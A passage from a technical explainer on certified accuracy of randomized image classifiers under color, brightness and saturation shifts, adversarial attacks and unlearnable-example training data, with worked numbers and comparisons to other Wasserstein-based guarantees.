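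The exact methods have the same difficulty. Afifi and Brown found that correcting finished images with one multiplier per channel, as gray-world does, gave inadequate results. Dividing each channel by its maximum also applies one multiplier per channel, so it should be inadequate too. A normalization that provably removes every color shift may therefore remove only part of a real color cast.

They also tested real camera processing. From 518 raw photographs of CIFAR-10 objects, they produced 15,098 images with correct and incorrect settings. They removed the images where automatic white balance had visibly failed. AlexNet's accuracy was 79.2% on the remaining automatic images and 73.4% on images with various fixed settings. Correcting the fixed-setting images with a nonlinear method learned from examples raised accuracy on them to 77.2%.

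Adding simulated white-balance errors to the training images helped even more, raising accuracy on the miscolored photographs to 78.8% without any correction. Adding random numbers to the three color channels during training still gave 77.9%, although it produces quite unrealistic colors. A network trained on random color shifts for the certificate would probably gain some of this practical robustness, although the proof does not cover it.

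A developer who controls the camera could make the guarantee cover white-balance errors exactly by applying the random multipliers to the raw values, right after the white balance and before the nonlinear steps. At that point, a wrong white-balance setting is a true color shift, as long as no value has clipped, and later processing cannot increase the total variation between the randomized copies. This would not help with images that arrive as finished files because, as Afifi and Brown note, the data needed to undo the camera's processing is rarely available.

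## What is guaranteed when brightness and saturation shift?

Besides hue, software can give each pixel a saturation s and a brightness v, both between 0 and 1. A pixel's brightness is the largest of its red, green and blue values. Kumar and colleagues shift these two numbers with the parameters θS and θV and leave the hue unchanged:

s becomes (s + (2^θS − 1) · s_mean) / M,

v becomes (v + (2^θV − 1) · v_mean) / M.

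Here s_mean and v_mean are averages over the whole image. M is the largest saturation or brightness anywhere in the image after the additions, and it divides both.

In an image with a mean brightness of 0.4, the shift θV = 1 adds 0.4 to every pixel, so pixels of brightness 0, 0.4 and 1 become 0.4, 0.8 and 1.4. Dividing by M = 1.4 gives 0.286, 0.571 and 1. The mean is now 0.571, so a second shift of the same size adds 0.571 and divides by 1.571, which gives 0.545, 0.727 and 1. A single shift of θV = 2 adds 1.2, three times the original mean, and divides by 2.2, which gives the same result.

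This works because a shift multiplies the mean by 2^θ before the division, so the second shift adds (2^θ₂ − 1) · 2^θ₁ times the original mean. The two additions sum to 2^(θ₁+θ₂) − 1 times that mean. The divisions combine as they do for color shifts. So the transformation has additive composability, which the accuracy theorem requires.

### Closer to haze than to a brighter lamp

Turning up a lamp or lengthening the exposure multiplies every value by about the same factor, but the shift θV adds the same amount everywhere. In the example, black becomes a dark gray of 0.286 while white stays white, so the contrast falls to 71% of what it was.

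Changing only the exposure doesn't change the image the classifier receives. As with color shifts, the method first scales each image so that its largest color value is 1, which cancels any factor common to all the values. A camera's lower exposure in a dim room therefore doesn't reduce accuracy, as long as no values have clipped, but the guarantee doesn't cover the extra sensor noise.

Glare in a lens, which spreads a veil of white light over the picture, comes closer to the shift but still doesn't match it exactly. For example, a pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 has a saturation of 0.5. Adding 0.4 to each value and dividing by 1.4 gives 0.57, 0.43 and 0.43, with a saturation of 0.25. The shift θV = 1 gives the same brightness of 0.57 but divides the saturation by 1.4, which lowers it only to 0.36. No θ reproduces a veil over a colored image, so the distance between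 the clear and the veiled image is infinite.

### Saturation shifts turn white walls pink

The shift θS adds the same amount to the saturation of every pixel, including gray ones. A gray pixel has a saturation of 0 and no defined hue, but software conventionally stores its hue as 0°, which is red. Any increase in saturation therefore turns the pixel reddish.

Suppose an image has a mean saturation of 0.3 and a maximum saturation of 0.8. The shift θS = 1 adds 0.3, so M is 1.1. A white pixel then gets a saturation of 0.27 and a brightness of 0.91, which makes it pink (RGB 0.91, 0.66, 0.66). In a real photograph of a white wall, few pixels are exactly gray. Sensor noise makes one pixel slightly green and its neighbor slightly blue, and the shift turns these invisible differences into colored speckle. Kumar and colleagues do not discuss gray pixels.

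The saturation control in a camera or photo editor typically multiplies saturation instead of adding to it, so gray stays gray. The guarantee does not cover that kind of change.

Because the two formulas share M, each parameter also affects the other quantity. In this example, raising the saturation dims the whole image by 9%. To cancel changes in exposure, the classifier would have to rescale the dimmed image so that its largest color value was 1 again. Brightness would then have a different divisor from saturation, and the image would leave the family. A developer therefore cannot have both the protection against exposure changes that rescaling provides and the full guarantee for saturation.

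Black pixels also cause a small gap in the proof, which works in hue, saturation and brightness. Image files store red, green and blue values, and a black pixel is 0, 0, 0 whatever its saturation. Saving an image after a shift that raises only the saturation therefore erases the black pixels' new saturation. A later brightening then turns them gray, whereas a single shift in both saturation and brightness would have turned them dark red.

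### Why the parameters cannot be negative

Kumar and colleagues prove composability only for parameters of 0 or more. The algebra would also work for negative parameters, but the results might not be valid images. With a mean brightness of 0.4, θV = −1 subtracts 0.2 from every pixel's brightness, so a black pixel would end up at −0.2, and clipping that to 0 would break composability.

The distance therefore depends on direction. In the first example, the distance from the clear image to the hazy one is 1, but the distance from the hazy image to the clear one is infinite. As stated, a certificate computed on clear images covers reduced contrast and added saturation, but not increased contrast or reduced saturation.

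The proof covers somewhat more cases than the formal statement. Total variation is symmetric, so the bound also holds when a model is certified on hazy images and then applied to the clear images that θ would turn into them. It also holds when brightness rises and saturation falls, provided both images can be produced from a common third image using non-negative parameters. This helps little in practice, because one black pixel rules out any darkening, one gray pixel rules out any subtraction of saturation, and most photographs contain pixels close to both.

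### What the certificate costs

The noise must also be non-negative. The randomized model draws θS and θV independently and uniformly between 0 and a, so nearly every copy is hazier or more saturated than the original. The distance is the ℓ1 norm, θS + θV, and the loss bound is the earlier one for uniform noise, ψ(ε) = min(ε/a, 1).

| Average shift ε | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost at a = 8 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
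| Points lost at a = 12 | 4.2 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 33.3 |

The bound is nearly exact. If every image shifts by 1 in each parameter, ε is 2 and the bound at a = 12 is 16.7 points, while the true total variation between the two squares of noise is 16.0 points. The bound is the same if half of the images shift by 2 in each parameter and the rest don't shift, because ψ is a straight line up to a.

A loss of 10 points at a = 12 corresponds to ε = 1.2. If the whole shift goes into brightness, black in the example image rises to 0.34 and the contrast drops by a third, an obvious change. At a = 8, the same loss corresponds to only ε = 0.8. Raising a from 8 to 12 reduces the loss by ε/24, or about 4 points at ε = 1, so the stronger noise helps at that shift size only if it lowers the model's starting accuracy by less than about 4 points.

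Kumar and colleagues publish the resulting accuracies only as curves. They tested only CIFAR-10 in the first version of the paper, but later added SVHN and report similar trends on both.

Their comparison with an undefended model uses training noise of 8 and smoothing noise of 12. To shift the test images, they draw both parameters uniformly between 0 and b, so the average ℓ1 size of the shift is exactly b. The overstatement found for color shifts does not recur here, because the two parameters have separate effects unless an image is entirely gray. They report that the certified accuracy is often above the undefended model's measured accuracy. However, they say this of all three kinds of shift together, so it does not establish how large a brightness shift has to be before the certified accuracy is higher.

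### How much of the image survives the noise

The larger θV is, the less contrast the image has. The table uses the same example image, with a mean brightness of 0.4, and assumes that brightness sets the maximum M. The middle column gives the difference between the image's darkest and brightest pixels on a 256-level scale.

| θV | Gray levels of contrast | Points lost at a = 12 if every image shifts this far |
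|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 0 |
| 1 | 183 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 116 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 37 | 33.3 |
| 6 | 10 | 50.0 |
| 8 | 2 or 3 | 66.7 |
| 12 | less than 1 | 100 |

At θV = 12, the copy's contrast is 1,639 times weaker than the original's. A network can still work with this copy if the software stores the values as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which still separate all the original gray levels. The 16-bit format that many systems use to save time would leave only one or two steps between black and white.

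The random copies also depend on θS. Suppose that saturation in the example image also averages 0.4 and reaches 1 somewhere. The larger of the two parameters then determines M, and therefore how much contrast remains. With a = 12, the larger parameter exceeds 8 in 56% of draws. The base model's training noise stopped at 8, so these copies are outside the range it was trained on. In 40% of draws, the brightness contrast is less than one gray level.

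The noise does not change hue, but how visible the hue remains depends on the difference between θS and θV. If θS is far larger, the picture goes almost black, and if θV is far larger, it goes almost gray. If they are within 4 of each other, which happens in 56% of draws, an average pixel keeps roughly 16 or more levels of color difference. Such a copy looks like a map of the image's hues at even brightness, and a network could still recognize many shapes in it. The base model may rely on hue for much of its accuracy under this noise, but Kumar and colleagues do not examine this.

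Floating-point numbers don't help when the shift occurs in the camera's actual images, because a camera that records 256 levels rounds the image before the model adds noise. After a brightness shift of θV = 8, only two or three steps of contrast and about one step of color remain, and no classifier can recover the rest. Rounding also takes the recorded image out of the family, as explained earlier. This matters little at an ε of 1 or 2, but at 6 or 8 the ball consists largely of images that a computer can represent but the camera can't record.

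### Undoing the shift directly

As with color, a fixed rule can remove the whole family of shifts without noise. Subtracting the mean brightness from every brightness value and the mean saturation from every saturation value cancels both additions. Dividing the results by the standard deviation of the brightness then cancels the common divisor M, which is all that remains of the shift. A network that receives only these normalized values and the hues gives the same answer before and after any shift, so ψ = 0. The rule also handles negative parameters. It fails only for an image of uniform brightness, which would need a separate rule.

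This weakens the comparison with the undefended model, which was not trained on flattened images. A fairer baseline would apply the normalization first, and its accuracy would be a flat line in the same plot. Kumar and colleagues do not test such a model. It would lose the absolute level of brightness and saturation, which matters for telling fog from clear air but probably not for telling a truck from a cat.

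The normalization cannot restore detail that a camera has lost to rounding. Stretching 10 gray levels over the full range leaves steps 26 levels wide. The randomized model has the same limit, and it then adds further haze.

### Brightness in per-image certificates

Li and colleagues base their per-image certificates on the additive brightness change described earlier, with a positive or negative amount, and treat contrast as a separate transformation. On an entirely gray image, the shift of Kumar and colleagues combines the two by adding an amount c and then multiplying by 1/(1 + c), so that white stays white. On colored images the two definitions differ, as the veil example showed.

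Undefended networks are sensitive to additive changes. Li and colleagues report that an attacker who picks brightness changes at random within ±40% reduces an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

θV measures a brightness shift relative to the image's own mean, whereas an additive change of 0.1 means the same for every image. At θV = 1, an image with a mean brightness of 0.1 keeps 91% of its contrast, while one with a mean of 0.6 keeps 63%. If glare adds about 0.2 to every image, a developer cannot convert this into a single θ and has to compute log₂(1 + 0.2/v_mean) for each image, then average the results. Dark images will dominate that average.

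Additive noise also preserves contrast. To limit the loss to 8.3 points for an added brightness of 0.4, Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.9, nearly twice the range from black to white. Most of the noisy copies would clip to solid black or white in a 256-level file, but in floating point the differences between pixels would be the same as in the original. The network would only have to learn to ignore a constant, whereas with the transformation of Kumar and colleagues it must also learn to recognize objects at a thousandth of their normal contrast.

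The best noise also differs between per-image certificates and the accuracy theorem. For transformations with few parameters, Li and colleagues found that exponential noise usually gives the strongest per-image certificates. Exponential noise is never negative, and larger values are steadily less likely, so it would suit the brightness and saturation shift. But the accuracy theorem bounds its accuracy loss by 1 − e^(−ε/m), where m is the mean of each parameter. With a mean of 6, the same as for uniform noise between 0 and 12, a shift of ε = 1 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 15.4 points, compared with 8.3 for uniform noise.

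Exponential noise gives better per-image certificates than uniform noise because these certificates use the probability that the base model labels copies of the image correctly. If the base model is right on 99% of copies and one parameter shifts, the majority label provably holds for shifts up to 3.9m with exponential noise, but only up to 0.98m with uniform noise. Shifting uniform noise upward creates copies that the original image could not produce, and the proof must assume that the model mislabels all of them. Shifting exponential noise upward creates no such copies, so a high probability of correct labels on the original image limits the error rate on the shifted one. The accuracy theorem does not use this probability, so this property does not improve its bound.

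## What does the guarantee say about attackers and deliberately poisoned training data?

An attacker who alters images before they reach a classifier causes a distribution shift. Write Adv(x) for the altered version of an image x. As with any known pairing of images, the average size of the changes is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance:

W(D, D̃) ≤ E over x drawn from D of ‖Adv(x) − x‖₂.

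Kumar and colleagues apply the theorem to such attacks by adding Gaussian noise to every pixel value and measuring distance with the ℓ2 norm. The ball now contains changes of every kind, including sensor noise and stuck pixels, because the distance between any two images is finite. But the changes have to be small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by only 2.3 steps out of 255 gives a distance of 0.5.

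| Average size of the change | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost at σ = 0.25 | 15.9 | 38.3 | 68.3 | 95.4 |
| Points lost at σ = 0.5 | 8.0 | 19.7 | 38.3 | 68.3 |
| Points lost at σ = 1 | 4.0 | 9.9 | 19.7 | 38.3 |

### An attacker who saves the budget for fragile images

An attacker whose average change is limited can leave some images alone and change others more. Suppose an undefended classifier is wrong on 10% of images. Another 45% need a change of at least 0.1 to cause an error, and the remaining 45% need at least 0.5. An attacker limited to 0.045 on every image causes no new errors, but one limited to 0.045 on average can change each image that needs only 0.1 and leave the rest alone, which lowers accuracy from 90% to 45%.

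The best strategy against a classifier without randomness is to attack the images that need the smallest changes first, since every new error counts the same. Kumar and colleagues build their baseline attacker this way, using the Carlini-Wagner attack, an optimization method that searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that makes a network mislabel an image. If that change is smaller than a threshold γ, the attacker uses it, and otherwise leaves the image unaltered. Raising γ gives a curve of accuracy against average change.

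They estimate the average change from test images and add the Hoeffding margin mentioned earlier, at 99% confidence. No change exceeds γ, so with 10,000 test images the margin is about 0.015γ. Adding the margin shifts the undefended model's curve slightly to the right, which favors that model.

They also test an attacker who needs no such estimate. The attacker always makes a change if its size is at most γ, and makes a larger change of size s with probability γ/s. This keeps the average change to each image at or below γ, but wastes some of the budget on robust images.

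For CIFAR-10, the randomized models use ResNet-110 networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained with Gaussian noise. For SVHN, Kumar and colleagues trained ResNet-20 networks in the same way. The training noise and smoothing noise are always equal. Kumar and colleagues plot the results as curves and report in the text a large gap between the certified accuracy and the undefended model's accuracy under attack.

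This comparison is stricter than the one for color shifts, where the undefended model faced only random changes. Here both models face an attacker, and a better attack than Carlini-Wagner could only lower the undefended model's accuracy. The baseline is still easy to beat, because undefended networks are known to fail under tiny changes. The comparison does not include a network trained on attacked images, which would probably hold up much better, although without a proof.

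### Attacking the randomized model

The certified accuracy is a lower bound, so Kumar and colleagues also attack the randomized model to see how far above that bound its accuracy stays in practice. Attacking this model efficiently is harder than attacking one without randomization, because each change has only some probability of causing an error, which depends on the noise.

Their attack adapts one from *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. For each image it works as follows:

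1. For each of 16 sizes from 1/8 to 2, search for the most harmful change of that size. The search takes 20 steps and averages over 128 noise draws at each step.
2. Estimate from 100 noise draws how much each change raises the probability of an error, and divide the increase by the size of the change.
3. Use the largest change for which this ratio exceeds a threshold γ. If there is none, leave the image unaltered.
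4. Measure accuracy with 100 fresh noise draws.

Step 4 needs fresh draws because the change the attacker picks looked effective on the earlier draws partly by luck. Scoring it on those same draws would overstate the damage.

Kumar and colleagues tried two goals for the search in step 1. One maximizes the loss of the averaged prediction, which suits a model that takes a vote. The other maximizes the average loss over separate noisy copies, which suits a model that uses a single copy. They report that the choice made very little difference. They show the accuracies under attack only as curves.

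Those curves show what one attack achieved, and a stronger attack could lower them. Step 3 can waste budget. Suppose a change of size 0.5 raises the probability of an error by 0.6, and a change of size 2 raises it by 0.7. With γ = 0.3, the rule chooses the larger change because 0.7/2 = 0.35, which is above γ. The attacker then uses an extra 1.5 of the budget to gain 0.1, when the same amount would have raised the probability of an error more on another image. The evaluation also uses only a tenth of each dataset. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and changes of up to size 2, the Hoeffding margin grows to almost 0.1, which makes the attack look somewhat less efficient than it was. No attack within the budget can push accuracy below the certificate, so the true worst case lies between the certified curve and the attacked one.

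### The attacker has to commit before the random draw

The theorem covers an attacker who knows the network, but only if the model draws its noise after the attacker has chosen the change. For example, suppose the base model has a flat boundary and every image gets a correct label with probability 0.9. With an average budget of 0.5σ, the theorem guarantees 70% accuracy. If the attacker sees the noise first, they can use the budget only on noisy copies that land just inside the correct region, where a small change is enough to move them out, and reduce accuracy to about 36%.

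Defenses that apply a random transformation to each input, without a proof of robustness, have a poor record. Attackers usually respond by averaging over many random draws when computing how to change the image, but Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) that this was often unnecessary. They ran ordinary attacks, with no averaging, against five published defenses, and the attacks succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images. A defense that rotated each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction failed every time against an untargeted attack. The accuracy theorem already allows for attackers who average over the noise, so its lower bound on accuracy does not depend on how thoroughly the defense has been tested.

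Gao and colleagues also describe a trade-off in the randomized model. In their example, points from two equally common classes scatter around −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier decides by the sign. It is right 84.1% of the time, or 69.1% if an attacker moves every point by 0.5 toward the other class. Adding centered Gaussian noise with σ = 1 to the input changes these figures to 76.0% and 63.8%. The noise reduces the drop in accuracy under attack, but the noisy classifier is less accurate than the original with or without the attack. Taking a majority vote over many noise draws restores the original classifier, including its greater sensitivity to the attack.

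The sign is already the best rule for that task, so noise could only make it worse. Real networks are much more fragile than their task requires, which is why randomization can help them.

### When the whole shift falls on one group

Natural shifts can concentrate on a few images as well. Suppose a company has cameras at ten sites, each supplying a tenth of its images, and the average color shift is ε = 1. With smoothing noise σ = 10, the company's overall accuracy can fall by at most 4.0 points. But if the whole shift occurs at one site, images there shift by 10 on average, and accuracy at that site may fall by as much as 38.3 points.

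A color shift of size 10 is far larger than any lamp could cause. A household bulb causes a shift of about 1, so if one site in ten replaces daylight with such bulbs, ε is about 0.1. At σ = 10, accuracy at that site then falls by at most 4.0 points. At σ = 0.8, the bound on the overall loss is only 5.0 points, but the bound for the affected site is 46.8 points.

The remedy is to certify each group separately. Theorem 1 holds for any distribution, so it also holds for the images from a single site. If the average shift within a group is ε_g, accuracy in that group falls by at most ψ(ε_g). A developer who knows only the overall average shift ε and the group's share p of all images can use the bound ψ(ε/p), because the group's total shift cannot exceed the total across all images.

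This works only if the shift keeps every image in its group. Grouping images by camera location meets that condition, and so does grouping them by correct label, which the distance already keeps fixed. Each of the ten equally common classes in CIFAR-10 therefore has a guarantee of ψ(10ε), which the developer can compute from the same test run. Groups defined by appearance, such as "dark photographs", don't qualify, because a shift can move an image from one group to another.

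Kumar and colleagues report certificates only for whole datasets. Certifying by group requires labeled test images from every group, and each estimate then uses fewer images. With 1,000 images per site, an accuracy of 88% and ten bounds that should all hold with 99.9% confidence, the sampling margin is about 4 percentage points, instead of 1 for the pooled data. But the developer learns which site has the weakest guarantee. The overall guarantee also improves a little, because the average of the bounds ψ(ε_g) over the groups is never more than ψ(ε).

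An attacker decides which group to target, so the developer can't measure ε_g in advance and has to rely on the bound ψ(ε/p), which is useless for small groups. If one person appears in one image out of 10,000 and the average budget is 0.01σ, the attacker can change that person's image by 100σ, and the bound on the accuracy loss is 100 points.

### Training images that teach a network nothing useful

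So far the attacker has altered the images given to a trained model. Someone can also alter the images a model trains on. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed this as a way to protect personal photographs that companies collect from the internet. The owner adds a faint pattern to each photograph before uploading it. A network trained on the altered photographs performs badly on ordinary ones.

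Huang and colleagues add a pattern to each training image to decrease a network's error, whereas the usual attack looks for a change that increases it. They train a proxy network on the images and, every few training steps, adjust the patterns so that the network predicts the correct labels more easily. They stop when the network makes hardly any errors. Another network that trains on these images later can reach a low error from the patterns alone, so training does little to make it learn what a truck or a cat looks like.

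No pixel value changes by more than 8 steps out of 255, which people can hardly see. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 network trained on clean images reached 94.77% accuracy on clean test images. This fell to 19.93% when each training image had its own pattern, and to 16.42% when all images of a class had the same pattern. When Huang and colleagues instead gave each image its own random noise, or noise that increased the error, the network still learned.

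The victim may not notice the poisoning. People who train a network usually set aside some of their images to check it on examples it has not seen. If these validation images come from the same poisoned collection, they contain the same helpful patterns, and the network does well on them.

### From poisoned validation images to clean ones

Kumar and colleagues apply the theorem by treating the clean images as one distribution and the poisoned images as the other. If no pattern is larger than ε, the Wasserstein distance between them is at most ε. The theorem holds for any base model, including one trained on poisoned data. The victim measures the randomized model's accuracy on poisoned validation images and subtracts ψ(ε) to get a lower bound on its accuracy on clean images, which the victim has never seen.

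The calculation requires validation images that are independent of one another and of the base model. The original method violates this, because all the patterns depend on a single proxy network, which in turn depends on all the images. Kumar and colleagues therefore change the attack so that it trains the proxy on separate images and then keeps it fixed. They compare this to a camera that makes its own photographs unlearnable. Such a camera would have access to only a few photographs, so it would probably come with a finished proxy. They divide CIFAR-10 into four parts:

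| Part | Images | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy training | 20,000 | train the proxy network, then discard |
| Training | 20,000 | poison, then train the victim's base model |
| Validation | 10,000 | poison, then measure the victim's accuracy |
| Test | 10,000 | leave clean, for the final evaluation |

They also limit each pattern's ℓ2 norm instead of the largest change to any pixel value, to match the distance in the theorem. Each pattern takes 20 optimization steps, with a step size of a tenth of the limit. Even with these changes, the attack remained highly effective against an undefended model, which had high validation accuracy but low test accuracy.

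Against the randomized model, they test two versions of the attack. The simpler one computes its patterns with an ordinary proxy. The adaptive one computes them for a proxy that receives noisy images, like the victim's model, and averages over eight noise draws. All results are means of five runs. The main plot uses smoothing noise of 0.4, for which the theorem allows these gaps between poisoned and clean accuracy:

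| Largest pattern, ε | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible gap in points | 9.9 | 24.5 | 46.8 | 78.9 | 97.0 |

At ε = 0.5, a validation accuracy of 90% would guarantee at least 43.2% accuracy on clean images, minus about one percentage point for sampling error. That is well above the 10% expected from guessing. A validation accuracy of 60% would guarantee only 13.2%.

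The last column corresponds to the original attack. Changing all 3,072 values by 8 steps gives an ℓ2 size of 1.74, and at that size the certificate guarantees almost nothing. Limiting the gap to 20 points would require a σ of about 3.4, more than three times the range from black to white. Changes of 8 steps are hard to see, so an owner can hide the patterns without making them small enough for the certificate to be useful.

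The measured gap between accuracy on poisoned validation images and on clean test images was much smaller than the theorem allows. In the first version of the paper, Kumar and colleagues report that the two accuracies stayed similar even for large patterns, but that overall accuracy was "reduced substantially", a remark missing from the ICLR version. The smoothing noise probably caused some of that reduction, and it would lower accuracy on clean data too.

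### Is this a hardness result?

The theorem limits the gap between poisoned and clean accuracy, so a poisoner with a small ε cannot give the randomized model a high validation accuracy and a very low clean accuracy at once. This is narrower than the claim by Kumar and colleagues, who call it a hardness result that demonstrates a fundamental limitation in producing unlearnable datasets. The theorem sets no minimum for clean accuracy until the victim has measured the validation accuracy. If the randomized model learns so little from the poisoned images that it labels only 30% of the validation images correctly, the certificate at ε = 0.5 guarantees no minimum clean accuracy, and an owner who wanted to keep the photographs from being useful has succeeded.

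The difference matters because unlearnable data has two possible purposes. Someone might sell a worthless classifier along with a poisoned validation set on which it performs well. The theorem limits this trick, which needs high validation accuracy. A buyer could add noise to the validation images, run the classifier on them, and subtract ψ(ε), but would have to trust that the seller started from genuine images and changed them by no more than ε. For an owner who wants to protect photographs, the only drawback of low validation accuracy is that the victim finds out sooner.

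If training works perfectly, the theorem does give a minimum accuracy. If some randomized model has accuracy A on clean images, the theorem gives it an accuracy of at least A − ψ(ε) on poisoned ones. If the victim's training finds a model that does at least as well on poisoned images, applying the theorem again gives that model an accuracy of at least A − 2ψ(ε) on clean images. At σ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, the victim would lose at most 20 points compared with A. At ε = 0.5, the possible loss is 94 points. No theorem guarantees that a network trained on 20,000 poisoned images will come that close to the best possible model, and the patterns are designed to prevent it.

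A victim with some clean labeled images can skip the certificate, because testing the model on 1,000 of them measures its clean accuracy to within a few points, however large the patterns are.

### Proofs from the owner's side

Data owners would like the opposite guarantee, an upper limit on the accuracy anyone can reach by training on their images. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, derive one by adding noise to a network's weights instead of its input. They train a surrogate network on the perturbed images, add Gaussian noise to its weights many times, and record each resulting network's accuracy on clean images. From these accuracies they compute a limit that holds, with a chosen probability, for networks whose weights are drawn from the same noise distribution with its center moved by at most η. For a probability of 90% and η equal to the noise level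 σ, the limit is the 98.9th percentile of the recorded accuracies.

The limit covers only networks with weights near the surrogate's. In a network with a million weights, the noise alone moves the weights by about 1,000σ, so moving the center by σ adds very little. Someone who trains from a different random start will usually end up with quite different weights, which the limit doesn't cover. The limit therefore doesn't conflict with Kumar and colleagues' lower bound, which holds for any weights but depends on the measured validation accuracy.

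Wang and colleagues also show that a victim can easily recover much of the lost accuracy. They took a ResNet-18 trained on Huang and colleagues' perturbed images and trained it further on 5% to 10% of the original CIFAR-10 images, allowing only small changes to its weights. This raised its accuracy from around 10% to nearly 80%.

In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) try to make the images ambiguous. The Bayes error of a distribution is the error rate of the best possible classifier, which is above zero when similar images have different labels. Their method moves images toward those of other classes, within a fixed limit, to raise an estimate of this error. They prove that the estimate does not decrease, which is much weaker than proving a limit on what a network can learn. The Bayes error of the perturbed images also limits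 accuracy only on those images, while the data owner cares about accuracy on clean ones.

The accuracy theorem allows this approach because it makes the poisoned images hard to classify instead of giving the victim a false sense of success. However, the theorem limits how hard they can be to classify. If a randomized model has accuracy A on clean images, its accuracy on the perturbed images is at least A − ψ(ε), so their Bayes error is at most 1 − A + ψ(ε). For A = 80%, σ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, this upper bound is 30%.

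Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when a victim mixes perturbed images with clean ones. Training on the clean half of CIFAR-10 alone gave 91.16% accuracy. Adding a perturbed half made with earlier methods raised this to 92.51%, while adding one made with the new method lowered accuracy to 69.68%. However, a victim who could tell the two halves apart would discard the perturbed one and return to 91.16%.

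*Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) likewise reports that existing methods protect less when only part of the data is perturbed. It also includes a test that perturbs only one CIFAR-10 class, birds. Accuracy on birds dropped to nearly zero, while the other classes were largely unaffected. An average over all classes would hide most of this damage. If the patterns were at most 0.5 in size, a certificate with σ = 0.4 would allow a gap of 5.0 points overall but 46.8 points for birds, so here too the victim would need to certify by class.

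### Pretrained networks

Most of these experiments train networks from scratch, but many developers start from a network pretrained on a large image collection. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire* that such networks often learn little from the patterns. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet reached 61.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after further training on the perturbed images of Huang and colleagues, and 84.10% after training on clean images. With another published method, it reached 82.72%, so that method had almost no effect. When Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers one after another with random ones, accuracy fell steadily, which suggests that pretraining made the network resistant to the patterns.

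They then designed patterns to overcome this. During optimization, they add the pattern for one class to images of another and adjust it until the network predicts the pattern's class, so that the pattern overrides what the network already recognizes in the picture. With the same limit of 8 steps per pixel value, the pretrained ResNet-18 reached only 14.40%. Methods for defeating unlearnable data also continue to appear, such as *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026).

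Neither pretraining nor further training on clean images comes with a proof, and new patterns can undo their benefit. The bound of Kumar and colleagues would also hold for these patterns, but it allows a gap of 97 points at σ = 0.4 when the patterns have their full permitted size of 1.74.

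## How does this guarantee compare with other guarantees under distribution shift?

Kumar and colleagues obtain a bound for every network by adding noise to its input. Methods that don't add noise need another condition to give a guarantee. Some require the network's loss to change smoothly with the image, and others require the shifted distribution to overlap with the original one.

### A price for every change

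*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) gives an earlier guarantee for Wasserstein balls. It also puts examples with different labels at an infinite distance, but it typically measures changes by the squared ℓ2 norm, so its radius ρ limits the mean squared change. If the mean squared change is at most ρ, the mean change is at most √ρ, and the accuracy theorem applies with ε = √ρ. However, a mean change of at most √ρ does not imply a mean squared change of at most ρ. For example, if one image in a hundred moves by 100 and the others don't move, the mean change is 1 but the mean squared change is 100.

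Their certificate limits the average loss, the quantity that training minimizes, instead of the error rate. Suppose an attacker has to pay a price γ for each unit of squared distance. The most they can gain from one image, after paying, is

φ(x, y) = maximum over x′ of [ℓ(x′, y) − γ‖x′ − x‖²],

where ℓ is the loss. For every distribution in the ball,

average loss ≤ γρ + E over D of φ.

For any original image and its shifted version, the loss on the shifted image is at most φ for the original plus γ times the squared distance between them. Averaging over all pairs gives the bound.

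For example, let the loss be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and suppose the smallest change that causes an error on any image has size 1. At γ = 1, the penalty for this change equals the loss it adds, so φ is 0 and the bound is ρ. If ρ is 0.25, the shift can cause errors on at most a quarter of the images.

The inequality requires no smoothness, but φ is hard to compute. A search that stops at a local peak underestimates φ, and the certificate may then be false. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst change is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, a common type that sets negative values to zero. No known algorithm solves NP-hard problems efficiently in general.

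They therefore require a smooth loss, one whose gradient changes by at most some constant L per unit of distance. If γ is large enough (L/2 suffices for squared distance), the penalty bends downward at least as strongly as the loss can bend upward. Any local maximum is then also a global one, so simple gradient ascent can find it. To make the loss smooth, they replace the ReLU units with exponential linear units (ELUs).

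On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Sinha and colleagues used a γ of about 0.37 and found that the penalized loss had the required shape for 98% of the training images. With this γ, a root-mean-square change of 0.5 adds 0.09 to the bound on the loss. For cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the loss on an error is at least 0.69, because the correct label then has a probability of at most one half. The extra 0.09 therefore allows up to 13 percentage points more errors than the average of φ alone. A useful bound against larger changes needs a smaller γ, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their method then becomes a heuristic.

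Their theorem also covers all possible settings of the network's weights at once, which adds a sampling term that grows with the model's complexity. They acknowledge that this term may be too large for security-critical use, and they omit it from their plots. The accuracy theorem applies to a model that is already fixed, so its sampling margin is one percentage point or less.

### Noise in place of a smoothness condition

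Other Wasserstein bounds use a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the loss itself can change. Kumar and colleagues object that the Lipschitz constant becomes extremely large for deep networks. Multiplying the limits for the separate layers gives a simple bound on this constant. If each of 20 layers can double a difference, the product is about a million, and a Wasserstein bound with that constant is useless for any visible change.

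Gaussian noise makes this inspection unnecessary, because the chance that the randomized model is right changes by at most about 0.4/σ per unit of distance for any network.

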